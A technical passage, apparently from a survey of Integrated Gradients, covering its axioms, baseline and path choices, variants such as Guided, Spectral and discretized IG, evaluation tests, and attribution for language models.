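Their counterexample uses F = x₁x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 0). The path goes from the baseline to (0, 1), then to (1, 1), and then to (1, 0). The output stays at 0 on the first leg, rises by 1 as x₁ increases, and falls by 1 as x₂ decreases, so the scores are (1, −1). A path that never doubles back must keep x₂ at 0 throughout and gives (0, 0), as does any average of such paths. Attribution along the counterexample's path satisfies every axiom in step 1, but it is not one of the methods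 that Friedman's theorem describes.

The same detour can break sensitivity. If F = x₁(1 − x₂), the output rises from 0 to 1 between the same two points, and only x₁ differs. On the detour, however, the output rises only on the last leg, while x₂ is moving. The scores are therefore (0, 1), which gives all the credit to x₂ even though it has the same value at both endpoints. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* thus incorrectly states that arbitrary paths keep sensitivity.

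Paths that double back also arise in ordinary work. The values of neurons inside the network can rise and fall as the input moves along IG's straight line, so an analyst who assigns credit to those neurons may be using such a path. Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether every method that satisfies the four axioms is at least an average over paths of some kind.

Step 2 has a different fault. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) uses F = x₁x₂ to show how symmetry constrains a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The score of x₁ is the area under the path, and that of x₂ is the area above it. The straight line gives each input 1/2. The curve x₂ = x₁² gives them 1/3 and 2/3, so it violates symmetry.

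But the axiom applies only if the two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. It places no restriction on a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1/2). Lerma and Lucas constructed a rule that uses the straight line whenever the axiom applies and a curve otherwise. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a neater one for features between 0 and 1, in which feature i follows

γᵢ(t) = x′ᵢ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × t^((xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²), for t from 0 to 1

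When two features have equal displacements, the exponents match and the features move together, as they do in IG. From (0, 0) to (1, 1/2), the exponents are 1 and 1/4, so x₂ moves faster at first. For F = x₁x₂, this path gives scores of 0.4 and 0.1, while IG gives 0.25 and 0.25. Both methods preserve symmetry as worded in the 2017 paper. Lerma and Lucas call their construction artificial and see no reason to abandon the straight line, but the proof of uniqueness still fails.

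Step 2 also excludes averages over several paths. The 2017 paper acknowledges that the Shapley–Shubik method passes once such averages count.

### The repair

Lundstrom and colleagues repaired step 1 with an axiom they call non-decreasing positivity. If the output never falls as the features move from their baseline values toward their input values, no feature may receive a negative score. This rules out the detour that scored (1, −1), because x₁x₂ stays at 0 along the direct route and so never falls. Sun and Sundararajan used a similar axiom, conditional nonnegativity, in 2011.

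Every method that satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity is an average over paths that never double back. The proof adds a linear function to the network so that the sum never falls as its inputs grow, which allows Friedman's theorem to apply. A steep enough linear function always exists because the slopes of a smooth network are bounded on a bounded region. For example, −x₁x₂ falls as its inputs grow from 0 to 1, but −x₁x₂ + x₁ + x₂ does not. The axioms fix the scores of the linear part, so linearity allows the proof to subtract them from the scores of the sum. Lundstrom and colleagues extend the result to networks with ReLU and max functions, provided the paths do not run along the corners of the function.

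For step 2, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add affine scale invariance, an axiom from the cost-sharing literature. It requires the scores to stay the same when we change a feature's units or zero point and adjust the model to match. For example, converting a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius should not change its score.

Among methods that use a single path with no doubling back, IG is the only one that satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance. The proof starts with a baseline of all zeros and an input of all ones. If one feature has a higher value than another for part of the path, there is a function that is symmetric in the two but changes only on that part. The two features then receive unequal scores, like the areas above and below the curve, and this violates symmetry. All the features must therefore increase together, which makes the path straight.

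Rescaling then extends the result to other inputs. If a baseline and input differ in every feature, changing each feature's units and zero point can turn the baseline into all zeros and the input into all ones. Affine scale invariance requires the scores to stay the same under this change, so the original path must be a stretched copy of the straight one, and therefore straight too. The curved path to (1, 1/2) violates this axiom. Measuring x₂ in units half as large turns the input into (1, 1), and the function, adjusted to match, becomes x₁x₂/2. The path is now straight and the scores are 0.25 and 0.25, whereas in the original units they were 0.4 and 0.1.

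This version still assumes a single path, and Shapley–Shubik satisfies both of its axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify the restriction by noting that one path requires the least computation. Their other characterisations drop the assumption:

| Methods under comparison | Axioms that leave only IG |
|---|---|
| Single paths that never double back | Symmetry preservation, affine scale invariance |
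| All methods with a baseline | Completeness, linearity, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity, proportionality |
| All methods with a baseline | Completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity (plus non-decreasing positivity for networks with ReLUs) |
| All methods with a baseline, for smooth functions | Linearity, a fixed rule for products of powers, continuity under Taylor approximation |

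IG did better in the joint-fund example because it satisfies proportionality, which requires each score to be proportional to its input when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero. Shapley values don't satisfy it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that the axiom seems more natural for sharing costs than for explaining networks. Dollars are interchangeable, but there is usually no reason to treat two entries of a word's embedding that way.

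Symmetric monotonicity requires that if the output is never more responsive to feature A than to feature B anywhere between baseline and input, A's score per unit of change in A must not exceed B's score per unit of change in B. The same comparison can also apply across two different networks.

The rule for products of powers gives each input credit in proportion to its exponent. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with a zero baseline, x₁ gets 100/101 of the output and x₂ gets 1/101, while Shapley gives them half each. A Taylor series expresses a smooth function as a sum of such products, so linearity and continuity extend the rule to the whole function. This argument works only where the series converges. For tanh, a common function inside networks, the series around zero converges only for inputs between about −1.57 and 1.57, so this characterisation covers less than the others.

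### Where the scores do not exist

These results apply only where IG is defined, and the 2017 conditions for that were too loose. The original proof of completeness assumed that the function is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas point to Cantor's staircase, a function that rises continuously from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere, so adding up its slopes gives 0 instead of 1. They proved completeness under stronger conditions. The function's rate of change must have an upper limit, which excludes the staircase, and the gradient must exist at almost every point on the path itself.

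Common networks meet the first condition but can violate the second, as in the earlier example of max(x₁, x₂), whose inputs tie along the whole line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). A network can compute this maximum as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ or as ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁. Software usually sets the slope of ReLU to 0 at its corner, which gives scores of (0, 1) for the first version and (1, 0) for the second. Each pair sums to 1, so the completeness check passes, but each pair violates symmetry, and the difference between them violates implementation invariance.

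Such ties can occur in practice. With a black baseline, two equally bright pixels stay equal along the whole line, so a unit that takes their maximum always has a tie. Replacing ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation, gives 1/2 each for both versions, however close the approximation is. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that the softplus scores converge to IG's wherever the line avoids the corners of the function.

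### What the axioms can justify

Sundararajan and colleagues hoped that axioms would rule out errors caused by the attribution method, as opposed to oddities in the data or the network. The axioms do rule out some of these errors. A method that satisfies dummy never credits a feature that does not affect the network's output, and one that satisfies implementation invariance gives f and g the same scores because they compute the same function. These guarantees require no experiments and hold for every network where the method is defined.

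Uniqueness supports IG less than it may appear to. Sun and Sundararajan point out that uniqueness theorems usually require a method to satisfy the axioms for all functions at once. An analyst has only one function to explain, and several methods may satisfy the same axioms on it. The theorems also depend on the choice of axioms. Sarpong and Commey argue that it is usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, because the answer depends on which axioms the user prefers.

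Researchers sometimes give up an axiom deliberately. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) distributes credit along the causal links between features and keeps all but one of the standard axioms. The exception is evidently the dummy axiom, since a feature that the network ignores can still get credit for influencing one that it uses. That indirect credit might be useful to someone studying how a disease leads to a diagnosis, but not to someone checking which columns of a table the network reads.

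Even a method that satisfies all six axioms may not answer a user's question. For example, a user may want to know whether removing x₂ would change the output of min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3). IG gives x₂ a score of 0, but setting x₂ to its baseline value of 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. Dummy guarantees that an irrelevant feature scores zero, but it does not guarantee that a feature with a zero score is irrelevant.

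## How much depends on the baseline and the path?

IG multiplies each feature's average gradient along the path by the feature's difference from its baseline value, so a feature equal to its baseline value scores exactly zero. A black pixel, for example, scores zero against a black baseline but can receive all of the attribution against a different one.

Consider a detector for a bright pixel next to a dark one, F = x₁(1 − x₂), where brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. The input is (1, 0), a white pixel beside a black one, and the output is 1. IG's scores depend on the baseline:

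| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Score of the white pixel | Score of the black pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| White (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The output rises by 1 from both baselines, but integrated gradients credits the first pixel when the baseline is black and the second when it is white. Both results are correct, because in each case the credited pixel is the only one that has to change to turn the baseline into the pattern.

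*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives a medical example. Suppose a model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient has a reading of 0, which would be fatal. With a baseline of all zeros, blood sugar gets no credit for the high risk score because the reading equals the baseline. In this model, zero represents dangerously low blood sugar rather than missing information.

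### What each baseline compares the input with

The common baselines for images correspond to different questions:

| Baseline | Question | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Black, or all zeros | Why this output and not the output for a black image? | Black pixels score zero, and zero can be a meaningful value |
| Blurred copy of the input | What does the fine detail add to the blurred picture? | Pixels that resemble their neighbours get little credit |
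| Uniform random noise | Why this output and not the output for random static? | A pixel that happens to match the noise scores about zero |
| Many training examples, with the scores averaged | Why this output and not the typical output for the training data? | The scores depend on the mix of examples and take more computation |

Sturmfels and colleagues also tried a baseline that sets each pixel to the allowed value farthest from its value in the input. Every pixel then differs from its baseline value, but the baseline contains a lot of information about the original image, so it represents missing information poorly.

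The last row of the table is a method called expected gradients, which Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*. It averages IG scores over baselines drawn from the training data:

EGᵢ(x) = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ

For each term in the average, the program draws a random training example x′ and a random position α between 0 and 1, and computes one gradient. The scores sum to the model's output for the input minus its average output over the baselines. Sturmfels and colleagues point out that this sum converges more slowly than IG's, because the samples have to cover both the positions on the line and the range of baselines.

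If half the training pairs in the detector example are black and half are white, expected gradients gives each pixel 1/2. Running IG once against the average image, which is grey, gives each pixel 0.375. Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with IG on 18 benchmarks that used synthetic data with correlated features. Expected gradients did better on 17, usually by a small margin, such as 3.73 against 3.67 on the first.

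Averaging over baselines reduces the problem of features scoring zero because they match the baseline, but doesn't always remove it. In a linear model, expected gradients gives a feature its coefficient times its distance from the training average, so a feature at exactly the average value still scores zero. The user also has to choose a set of examples instead of a single baseline. A hospital could get different scores by comparing a patient with all its patients or only with healthy ones.

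### Gradients between the baseline and the input

The straight line from the baseline to the image passes through inputs that the network never saw in training. With a black baseline, these are dimmed copies of the image, and with another photograph as the baseline, they look like double exposures. Training does not ensure that the network's gradients are sensible at these points.

Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, studied how such gradients add noise to the scores. For one photograph, the output hardly changed over the last 70% of the line, but the gradients stayed large. They pointed mostly in directions other than the line's, so their effects cancelled when summed over all pixels but remained in the scores of individual pixels.

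For example, let F = x₁ + 10(x₂ − x₃), with a baseline of all zeros and an input of all ones. The output rises by 1, but the scores are 1, 10 and −10. If x₂ and x₃ are background pixels, the heat map has two strong spots whose scores cancel out. Whether they count as noise is debatable, since the function is sensitive to the difference between those pixels.

Changing the path would not help in this example. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) shows that if the output is a sum of terms that each depend on one feature, every path between the same endpoints gives the same scores. A new path can move credit between features only where they interact.

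### Guided IG

Kapishnikov and colleagues tried to avoid the noise with a path that depends on the network's gradients. Their method, Guided IG, works as follows:

1. Start at the baseline and compute the gradient.
2. Among the features that have not yet reached their input values, select the 10% with the smallest absolute gradients.
3. Move only those features toward their input values, and credit each with its gradient times the distance it moved.
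4. Recompute the gradient at the new point and repeat until every feature matches the input.

The method takes about as many gradient computations as IG, but the steps for one image can't run in parallel because each point depends on the gradient at the previous one. The path can also stray far from the straight line. Kapishnikov and colleagues limit this with optional "anchors", points on the line that the path must pass through.

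For example, let F = x₁x₂ + x₁, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). At the baseline, the gradient is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so Guided IG moves x₂ first. The output stays at 0, so x₂ gets no credit. Then x₁ moves with a slope of 2, which makes the scores (2, 0), while IG's are (1.5, 0.5). Moving the low-gradient features first tends to concentrate credit on the others, which helps explain why Guided IG's heat maps look cleaner. But x₂ does matter, since setting it back to 0 would halve the output.

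The main test in the 2021 paper measures how well the scores separate an object's pixels, as marked by people, from the background. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, Guided IG raised the AUROC for an Inception network from IG's 0.655 to 0.712. On 165 retina images, IG scored 0.833, while Guided IG scored 0.619 without anchors and 0.863 with 20 anchors. The right amount of freedom for the path therefore depended on the data.

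Another test follows a path from an image through two random points and back to the image. Kapishnikov and colleagues argue that every pixel should score zero on this path, because any loop and its reverse cancel. On the Inception network, Guided IG's mean squared error was about a quarter of IG's.

Guided IG still gives no credit to a feature whose baseline value equals its input value, because that feature never changes along the path. Kavak and Wachinger point out that this holds for every path that keeps each feature between its baseline and input values. A path that lets such a feature leave its value and return can give it credit.

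### Newer paths

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, use a path that adds the broad structure of an image before its fine detail. For each colour channel, Spectral IG treats the difference between the input and the baseline as a matrix. Singular value decomposition writes this matrix as a sum of simple patterns σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, each made from one column and one row, where σᵢ measures the pattern's size. The path is

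γ(α) = x′ + Σᵢ φᵢ(α) σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

The weight φᵢ rises from 0 to 1, starting earlier for larger patterns. With the default settings, it rises between α = 0 and 0.4 for the largest pattern, between 0.3 and 0.7 for a pattern half that size, and between about 0.6 and 1 for the smallest.

Kim and colleagues mainly report DiffID, the difference between an insertion score and a deletion score. The deletion test removes pixels in order of their attributions and measures how fast the model's confidence falls. The insertion test adds pixels in the same order and measures how fast confidence rises. Spectral IG had the best DiffID of ten methods in seven of nine combinations of dataset and network. On ImageNet with the ResNet18 network, it scored 0.342, compared with 0.159 for IG and 0.251 for Guided IG. It took only about 16% longer than IG. On text, Spectral IG with its default settings did worse than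 IG in three of four tests.

*Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) follows curves learned by a generative model, which are meant to keep the path near realistic images. In tests by Kim and colleagues using ResNet18 on ImageNet, the method made almost no difference, with a DiffID of 0.160.

*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) replaces the baseline image with a target prediction that gives all classes equal probability. The method starts at the input and changes the image in small steps to move the model's prediction toward that target. It takes the square root of each probability, which places every possible prediction on a sphere, and steers the model's predictions along the shortest arc. It then adds up the gradients along the resulting path of images.

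Martino and Tschiatschek emphasise a variant of the insertion test that checks both the order of the scores and whether their sizes match the changes in the model's confidence. On ResNet-18, FRInGe scored 0.597 and IG 0.443. FRInGe had a higher average than all ten existing methods on five of six networks. On the ordinary insertion and deletion tests, the best of the ten was Blur IG, whose path runs from a blurred image to a sharp one.

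*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) keeps the straight-line path but draws baselines at random from it and averages their IG scores. This is equivalent to integrating once along the whole line, with more weight on gradients nearer the input. If every position is equally likely to be drawn, the scores sum to the output at the input minus the average output along the line. In the earlier example of 1 − ReLU(1 − x), from 0 to 2, that average is 0.75, so the only feature gets a score of 0.25 even though the output rises by 1.

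### Which axioms survive

| Method | Keeps | Gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gradients | Dummy, linearity, implementation invariance | Completeness relative to one baseline; the scores use an average instead |
| Guided IG | Completeness, sensitivity, dummy, implementation invariance, symmetry | Linearity, independence from units |
| Spectral IG | Completeness, dummy, linearity, implementation invariance | Symmetry between individual pixels |
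| FRInGe | Dummy, and completeness relative to the image it reaches | Linearity, a baseline fixed in advance |
| Path-sampled IG | Dummy, linearity, implementation invariance | Completeness relative to the original baseline |

Guided IG loses linearity because each function has its own path. It gives scores of (1/2, 1/2) for x₁x₂ and (1, 0) for x₁, which sum to (1.5, 0.5), but it gives (2, 0) for x₁x₂ + x₁. The scores also depend on units, because measuring a length in centimetres instead of metres divides its gradient by 100, and Guided IG may then move that feature earlier.

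Sarpong and Commey write that Guided IG also loses symmetry, but Kapishnikov and colleagues give a proof that Guided IG keeps it. The proof appears sound for the axiom as worded in 2017, because two interchangeable features with equal values have equal gradients, so the exact rule moves them together.

Kim and colleagues write that Spectral IG preserves all of IG's guarantees, but the symmetry they prove is a different one. If rotating an image by a quarter turn doesn't change the model's output, the heat map turns with the image. The 2017 axiom concerns any two interchangeable features, and Spectral IG can violate it. Take an image of four pixels with a black baseline, where the top row is (1, 1) and the bottom row is (1, 0). The largest pattern is approximately

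| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1.17 | 0.72 |
| Bottom | 0.72 | 0.45 |

The two top pixels are equal at the start and end of the path but not in between. If the output is their product and the largest pattern enters completely before the other one starts, Spectral IG gives the top-left pixel 0.28 and the top-right pixel 0.72, while IG gives them 1/2 each. The black pixel at the bottom right brightens to 0.45 before it returns to 0, so Spectral IG can give it credit but IG cannot.

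### How much of the gain comes from the path?

Methods that use a new path often change the baseline as well, so a better result may not come from the path. This is especially common with methods that use a generative model to turn random noise into the input image. These methods replace the black baseline with noise and the straight path with a curved one.

Kavak and Wachinger separated the two changes by keeping the noise baseline and straightening the path. They tested three image collections and two classifiers. With a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, the straight path did significantly better in 33 of 48 comparisons and worse in 3. With a second generative model, it did better in 10 and worse in 13, with no detectable difference in the rest. When they exchanged the noise baselines between images, so that no image started from the noise computed for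 it, the deletion score improved in all 12 settings.

They also drew a baseline from ordinary Gaussian noise and ran IG from it along a straight line:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| IG, black baseline | 0.264 | 0.277 |
| Guided IG, black baseline | 0.227 | 0.261 |
| Expected gradients | 0.174 | 0.372 |
| IG, one noise baseline | 0.127 | 0.347 |
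| Bent paths, one noise baseline, 16 paths | 0.099 | 0.417 |
| IG, 16 noise baselines | 0.090 | 0.458 |

A single noise baseline improved both scores without extra computation, while Guided IG improved only the deletion score. With 16 times the computation, averaging over 16 baselines did better than averaging over 16 bent paths from the same baseline. These tests fill removed pixels with the average training colour, which is probably close to the mid-grey at the centre of the noise, so they may favour a noise baseline. However, averaging over noise baselines also did better than IG on a test that removes no pixels, with the highest-scoring pixel on the object in 85% of cases, compared with 71% for IG.

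Kim and colleagues report a smaller test that also suggests the baseline matters more than the path. They computed DiffID for 500 ImageNet images with three baselines:

| Method | Black | Average colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Spectral IG leads IG by 0.189 with a black baseline but by only 0.010 with a blurred one, so most of its advantage in this test disappears when IG has a better baseline. Guided IG does best with the average colour. Spectral IG varies least across the three baselines, which is useful to someone who has to use a black one.

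### Why higher test scores don't settle the choice

Removing a pixel means replacing it with something, so deletion and insertion tests also need a baseline. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods with different replacements for the removed pixels. The ranking of the methods changed substantially depending on the replacement.

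They prove that this problem occurs even in linear models. If the test replaces features with zeros, IG and gradient × input are among the best possible methods. If it adds uniform noise to the features instead, the plain gradient is among the best. This is because replacing a feature with zero tests how much it contributes to the output, while adding noise tests how sensitive the output is to it. In the earlier example of the two investments, setting the first to zero removes far more of the final capital than setting the second to zero. But adding the same random amount has a much larger effect if it goes into the second, which has the larger coefficient.

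A test can also favour a method that resembles it. Martino and Tschiatschek suggest this may be why Blur IG leads on their insertion and deletion tests, which replace pixels with blurred ones. Sturmfels and colleagues found a similar pattern with baselines on 1,000 images. When they removed pixels by blurring them, the blurred baseline was among the best. When they replaced pixels with the average colour instead, the uniform noise and training data baselines also did well.

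The insertion test gives more stable rankings, but Picard and colleagues found that 80% of its score comes from images far from the training data. A method may do well on this test because it quickly restores something the network recognises, which isn't necessarily what the network used in the complete image. Retraining the network after removing pixels avoids this problem, and Spectral IG also did best on such a test. But the retrained network may learn to use features that the original ignored.

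Comparing the scores with human markings avoids removing pixels, but a method can match the markings without showing what the network uses. In the 2021 tests by Kapishnikov and colleagues, a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, scored 0.606 on one set of photographs, while IG scored 0.557. Sturmfels and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits after encoding the correct answer in the brightness of the top left corner. An edge detector produced an attractive outline of the digit, which would do well by human markings but hide the network's reliance on the corner. Expected gradients highlighted the corner.

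### Defending a baseline

The usual defence of baselines is that every causal comparison needs a contrast, as the earlier example of the late train illustrates. No mathematical result can determine which contrast to use, and asking for the true scores without naming a baseline is like asking how far away a town is without saying from where.

This supports using a baseline, but not any particular one. The user must explain why the contrast suits the question. Vu, Vo and colleagues (2025) do this in *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* for a network that classifies microscope slides of tissue. The network receives a list of numbers for each small patch of a slide, and they argue that a baseline of zeros may have an unintended meaning. The average patch is biased toward the most common class, and random patches may come from the same class as the slide. To explain why the network classifies a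 slide as containing a tumour, they therefore use patches from slides without tumours as the baseline.

A pathologist can understand that comparison and object to it, for example because the healthy slides came from another laboratory and used a different stain. A black image is harder to defend as a baseline unless someone wants to know how the picture differs from darkness. If two equally reasonable baselines give a feature scores with opposite signs, the sign depends on the comparison, and the user should report both results.

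The user's question is less helpful for justifying a path than a baseline. A doctor may want to compare a patient with a healthy person, but is unlikely to care whether blood sugar or blood pressure changes first along the path. The argument for the straight line therefore rests on its simplicity and the axioms it satisfies. Curved paths are supported by tests, but those tests use their own baselines, which affect the results.

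## How is the method applied to language models?

To apply IG to a language model, an analyst chooses an output to explain and a baseline for the text, then reduces the resulting scores to one per token. For example, a model should continue the prompt "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb such as "are". Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) used prompts like this in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* to study GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. If each word is one token, the prompt enters that model as 768 numbers for each of its five tokens, and IG gives a score to each of these 3,840 numbers.

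### Choosing the target

The target could be the logit, probability, or log probability of "are", or the logit for "are" minus the logit for "is".

A single logit can mislead because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. If "cabinet" raises every logit by 2, no probability changes, yet "cabinet" still gets credit for raising the logit for "are". Subtracting the logit for "is" from the logit for "are" cancels the shared amount. Because IG is linear, a token's score for this difference is its score for "are" minus its score for "is".

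The difference also narrows the question to why the model prefers a plural verb to a singular one, so a token that makes verbs in general more likely gets little credit. Hanna and colleagues compare groups of tokens when a prompt has many right answers. For "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", they subtract the total probability of the endings 00 to 41 from that of 42 to 99.

Integrated gradients can also give different scores for a probability and its logarithm. A probability p near 0 or 1 barely changes when its logit changes. At p = 0.001, the logarithm changes 1,000 times as much as the probability for the same small change in the logit. Using the logarithm therefore gives more weight to the early part of the path, where the prompt is still close to the baseline and the right answer is often unlikely.

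### Choosing a text baseline

Besides zeros, researchers use the embedding of the padding token or the mask token as the baseline. The padding token fills out short texts to a common length. Enguehard (2023) argues in *Sequential Integrated Gradients* that its embedding may happen to lie close to a real word's, because training does not shape it. Models such as BERT learn to predict the word behind a mask, so training shapes the mask embedding to stand in for missing words.

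The choice of baseline token makes a large difference. Comprehensiveness, a common test for text, removes the 20% of words with the highest scores and measures how far the probability of the predicted class falls. In *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, Sanyal and Ren (2021) used IG with a padding baseline to explain how DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, classifies the sentiment of film reviews, and got 0.248. Enguehard got 0.445 on the same task with a mask baseline. Both papers report 0.112 for gradient × input, which uses neither token, so the two tests appear comparable.

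Most current language models predict the next token and have no mask token to use as a baseline. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by using a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens at every position. The paper warns that ordinary models do not learn to treat either zeros or padding as "no information".

Researchers disagree about how well IG works for language models. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) compares one of its own gradient scores with a version averaged over 20 points between a zero baseline and the input. It finds that averaging distorts the scores and concludes that IG performs poorly for large language models. But *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attributions to steer a model's output, finds IG more reliable than plain gradients or gradients averaged over noisy inputs. *Jacobian Scopes* used a zero baseline, so its result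 is weaker evidence against IG with a better baseline.

*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025), a study of text classifiers, recommends a baseline whose output is close to zero, so that the scores add up to the output itself. When the output is the difference between "are" and "is", zero means that the model favours neither verb.

Another option is a contrast prompt, such as "The key on the cabinet". This is a poor baseline for ranking input tokens, because only "keys" differs and every other token scores zero. It is more useful for scoring activations inside the network, because changing that word alters the activations at every later position.

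### From embedding dimensions to token scores

The usual ways to combine the scores of a token's embedding dimensions are the sum and the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of squares. They can rank tokens differently, as in this example with two dimensions:

| Token | Scores of its dimensions | Sum | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.2, 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.22 |

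Token B contributes more according to the sum, but token A contributes more according to the norm. Only the sums preserve completeness, because they add up to 0.4, the change in the output, while the norms add up to 1.0.

The norm also discards the sign. Suppose the logit difference between "are" and "is" rises from 0.2 at the baseline to 3.0 at the prompt. The token sums might be 0.1 for "The", 3.1 for "keys", 0 for "on", 0.1 for "the" and −0.5 for "cabinet", which total 2.8. The negative score shows that the singular noun "cabinet" pushed the model toward "is", but a norm would count it as a positive contribution.

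Another problem with the norm is that it changes when we rotate the coordinates of the embedding space, even though the model's behaviour does not. For example, if we rotate them so that token A's displacement lies along one axis, its scores become 0.1 and 0, and its norm falls from 0.78 to 0.1. The sum is the better default because it is the dot product of the token's displacement and its average gradient, which rotation does not change.

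Enguehard adds up each word's scores and divides the total by the norm of all the scores in the text. This keeps the signs and order of the totals but removes their overall size, so an analyst can no longer tell whether the words changed the output by a lot or a little.

### Points that are not words

As with images, IG's straight line passes through inputs that the model was never trained on. For example, the vector halfway between the embeddings of "good" and a padding token usually isn't the embedding of any word. A mask baseline does not remove this problem, because even a diffusion model trains on masks and real tokens, not blends of the two.

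Sanyal and Ren's discretized IG replaces the straight line with a path that stays closer to real words. It builds the path backward, from the word to the baseline:

1. Choose an anchor from among the word's nearest neighbours in the embedding space.
2. If any coordinate of the anchor lies outside the range between the word and the baseline, move it back inside.
3. Use the adjusted vector as the next point on the path, and search for another anchor near the last one.
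4. After choosing all the points, multiply the gradient at each by the change to the next, and add up the results.

For example, suppose the word is at (1, 2), the baseline is at (0, 0), the anchor is at (0.7, 2.4), and the path has ten points. The anchor's first coordinate, 0.7, is between the baseline's and the word's, so the method keeps it. The second, 2.4, is too large, so the method replaces it with 1.8, which is one tenth of the way from the word to the baseline. The next point on the path is therefore (0.7, 1.8). Keeping every coordinate in range stops the path from doubling back.

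Sanyal and Ren tested their method on three models and three sets of reviews, and report that it did better than IG and other gradient methods in eight of the nine combinations. On DistilBERT, it reduced the average distance from a path point to the nearest word from 0.344 to 0.229, and raised comprehensiveness from 0.248 to 0.310. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) presents a later variant that places points evenly on the straight line, finds the nearest word to each, and then adjusts the coordinates.

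But when Enguehard repeated the comparison with a mask baseline, ordinary IG had higher comprehensiveness in all nine combinations. On DistilBERT with the same reviews, ordinary IG scored 0.445 and discretized IG scored 0.384. As in the image experiments, improving the baseline removed the apparent advantage of a new path.

Enguehard was more concerned that IG changes every word at once, so a sentence halfway along the path may mean something different from the original. Sequential IG moves one word at a time and leaves the others as written. For dimension j of word i, the score is

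SIGᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢⱼ − x̄ᵢⱼ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x̄ⁱ + α(x − x̄ⁱ)) / ∂xᵢⱼ] dα

Here x̄ⁱ is the sentence with only word i masked, and x̄ᵢⱼ is dimension j of the mask embedding. Adding up the scores for a word's dimensions gives F(x) − F(x̄ⁱ), the change in output from masking that word. Running the model on the full sentence, and then once with each word masked in turn, therefore gives the exact word scores before normalisation, without gradients.

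Sequential IG, like any method that removes one feature at a time, can thus miss words that matter when one can substitute for another. Suppose either of two words is enough for a positive review, as in F = 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂), with each input going from 0 to 1. Masking one word doesn't change F while the other remains, so sequential IG gives both words a score of 0, whereas standard IG gives each 1/2.

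Sequential IG had higher comprehensiveness than IG in seven of the nine combinations. But comprehensiveness measures how much the prediction changes when words are masked, which is close to what Sequential IG itself computes. Sequential IG also needs a separate path for every word. Enguehard's calculation for 2,000 long reviews took about five days with BERT on a single graphics processor.

### Answers longer than one token

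A language model writes an answer one token at a time, and each token is a separate prediction. IG can produce a table with a row for every answer token and a column for every token before it, but each row needs its own set of gradients. A less expensive option, which *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) adopts for attribution, is to explain the log-probability of the whole answer:

log P(y | x) = Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

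Here x is the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on are the answer tokens. One backward pass gives the gradient of the whole sum, so the number of passes no longer grows with the length of the answer. By linearity, each prompt token's score is the total of its column in the full table. The total can hide opposing effects, since a prompt token that adds 1 to the log-probability of one answer token and subtracts 1 from that of another scores zero.

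The calculation also treats the earlier answer tokens as given. Suppose the answer is "Paris, France". Once "Paris" is in the input, the model can predict "France" with little information from the prompt, so the prompt gets little credit for "France", even though it led the model to write "Paris".

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) scores a prompt token without gradients or an artificial baseline. The method compares the probability of the whole answer with its average probability when other tokens replace that prompt token, weighting each replacement by how likely it is in that context. The score is the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second. If the answer has a probability of 0.2 with the original token and 0.05 on average with the alternatives, the score is log 4, or about 1.39. The method compares real tokens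 instead of using an unfamiliar embedding, but the exact average covers the whole vocabulary.

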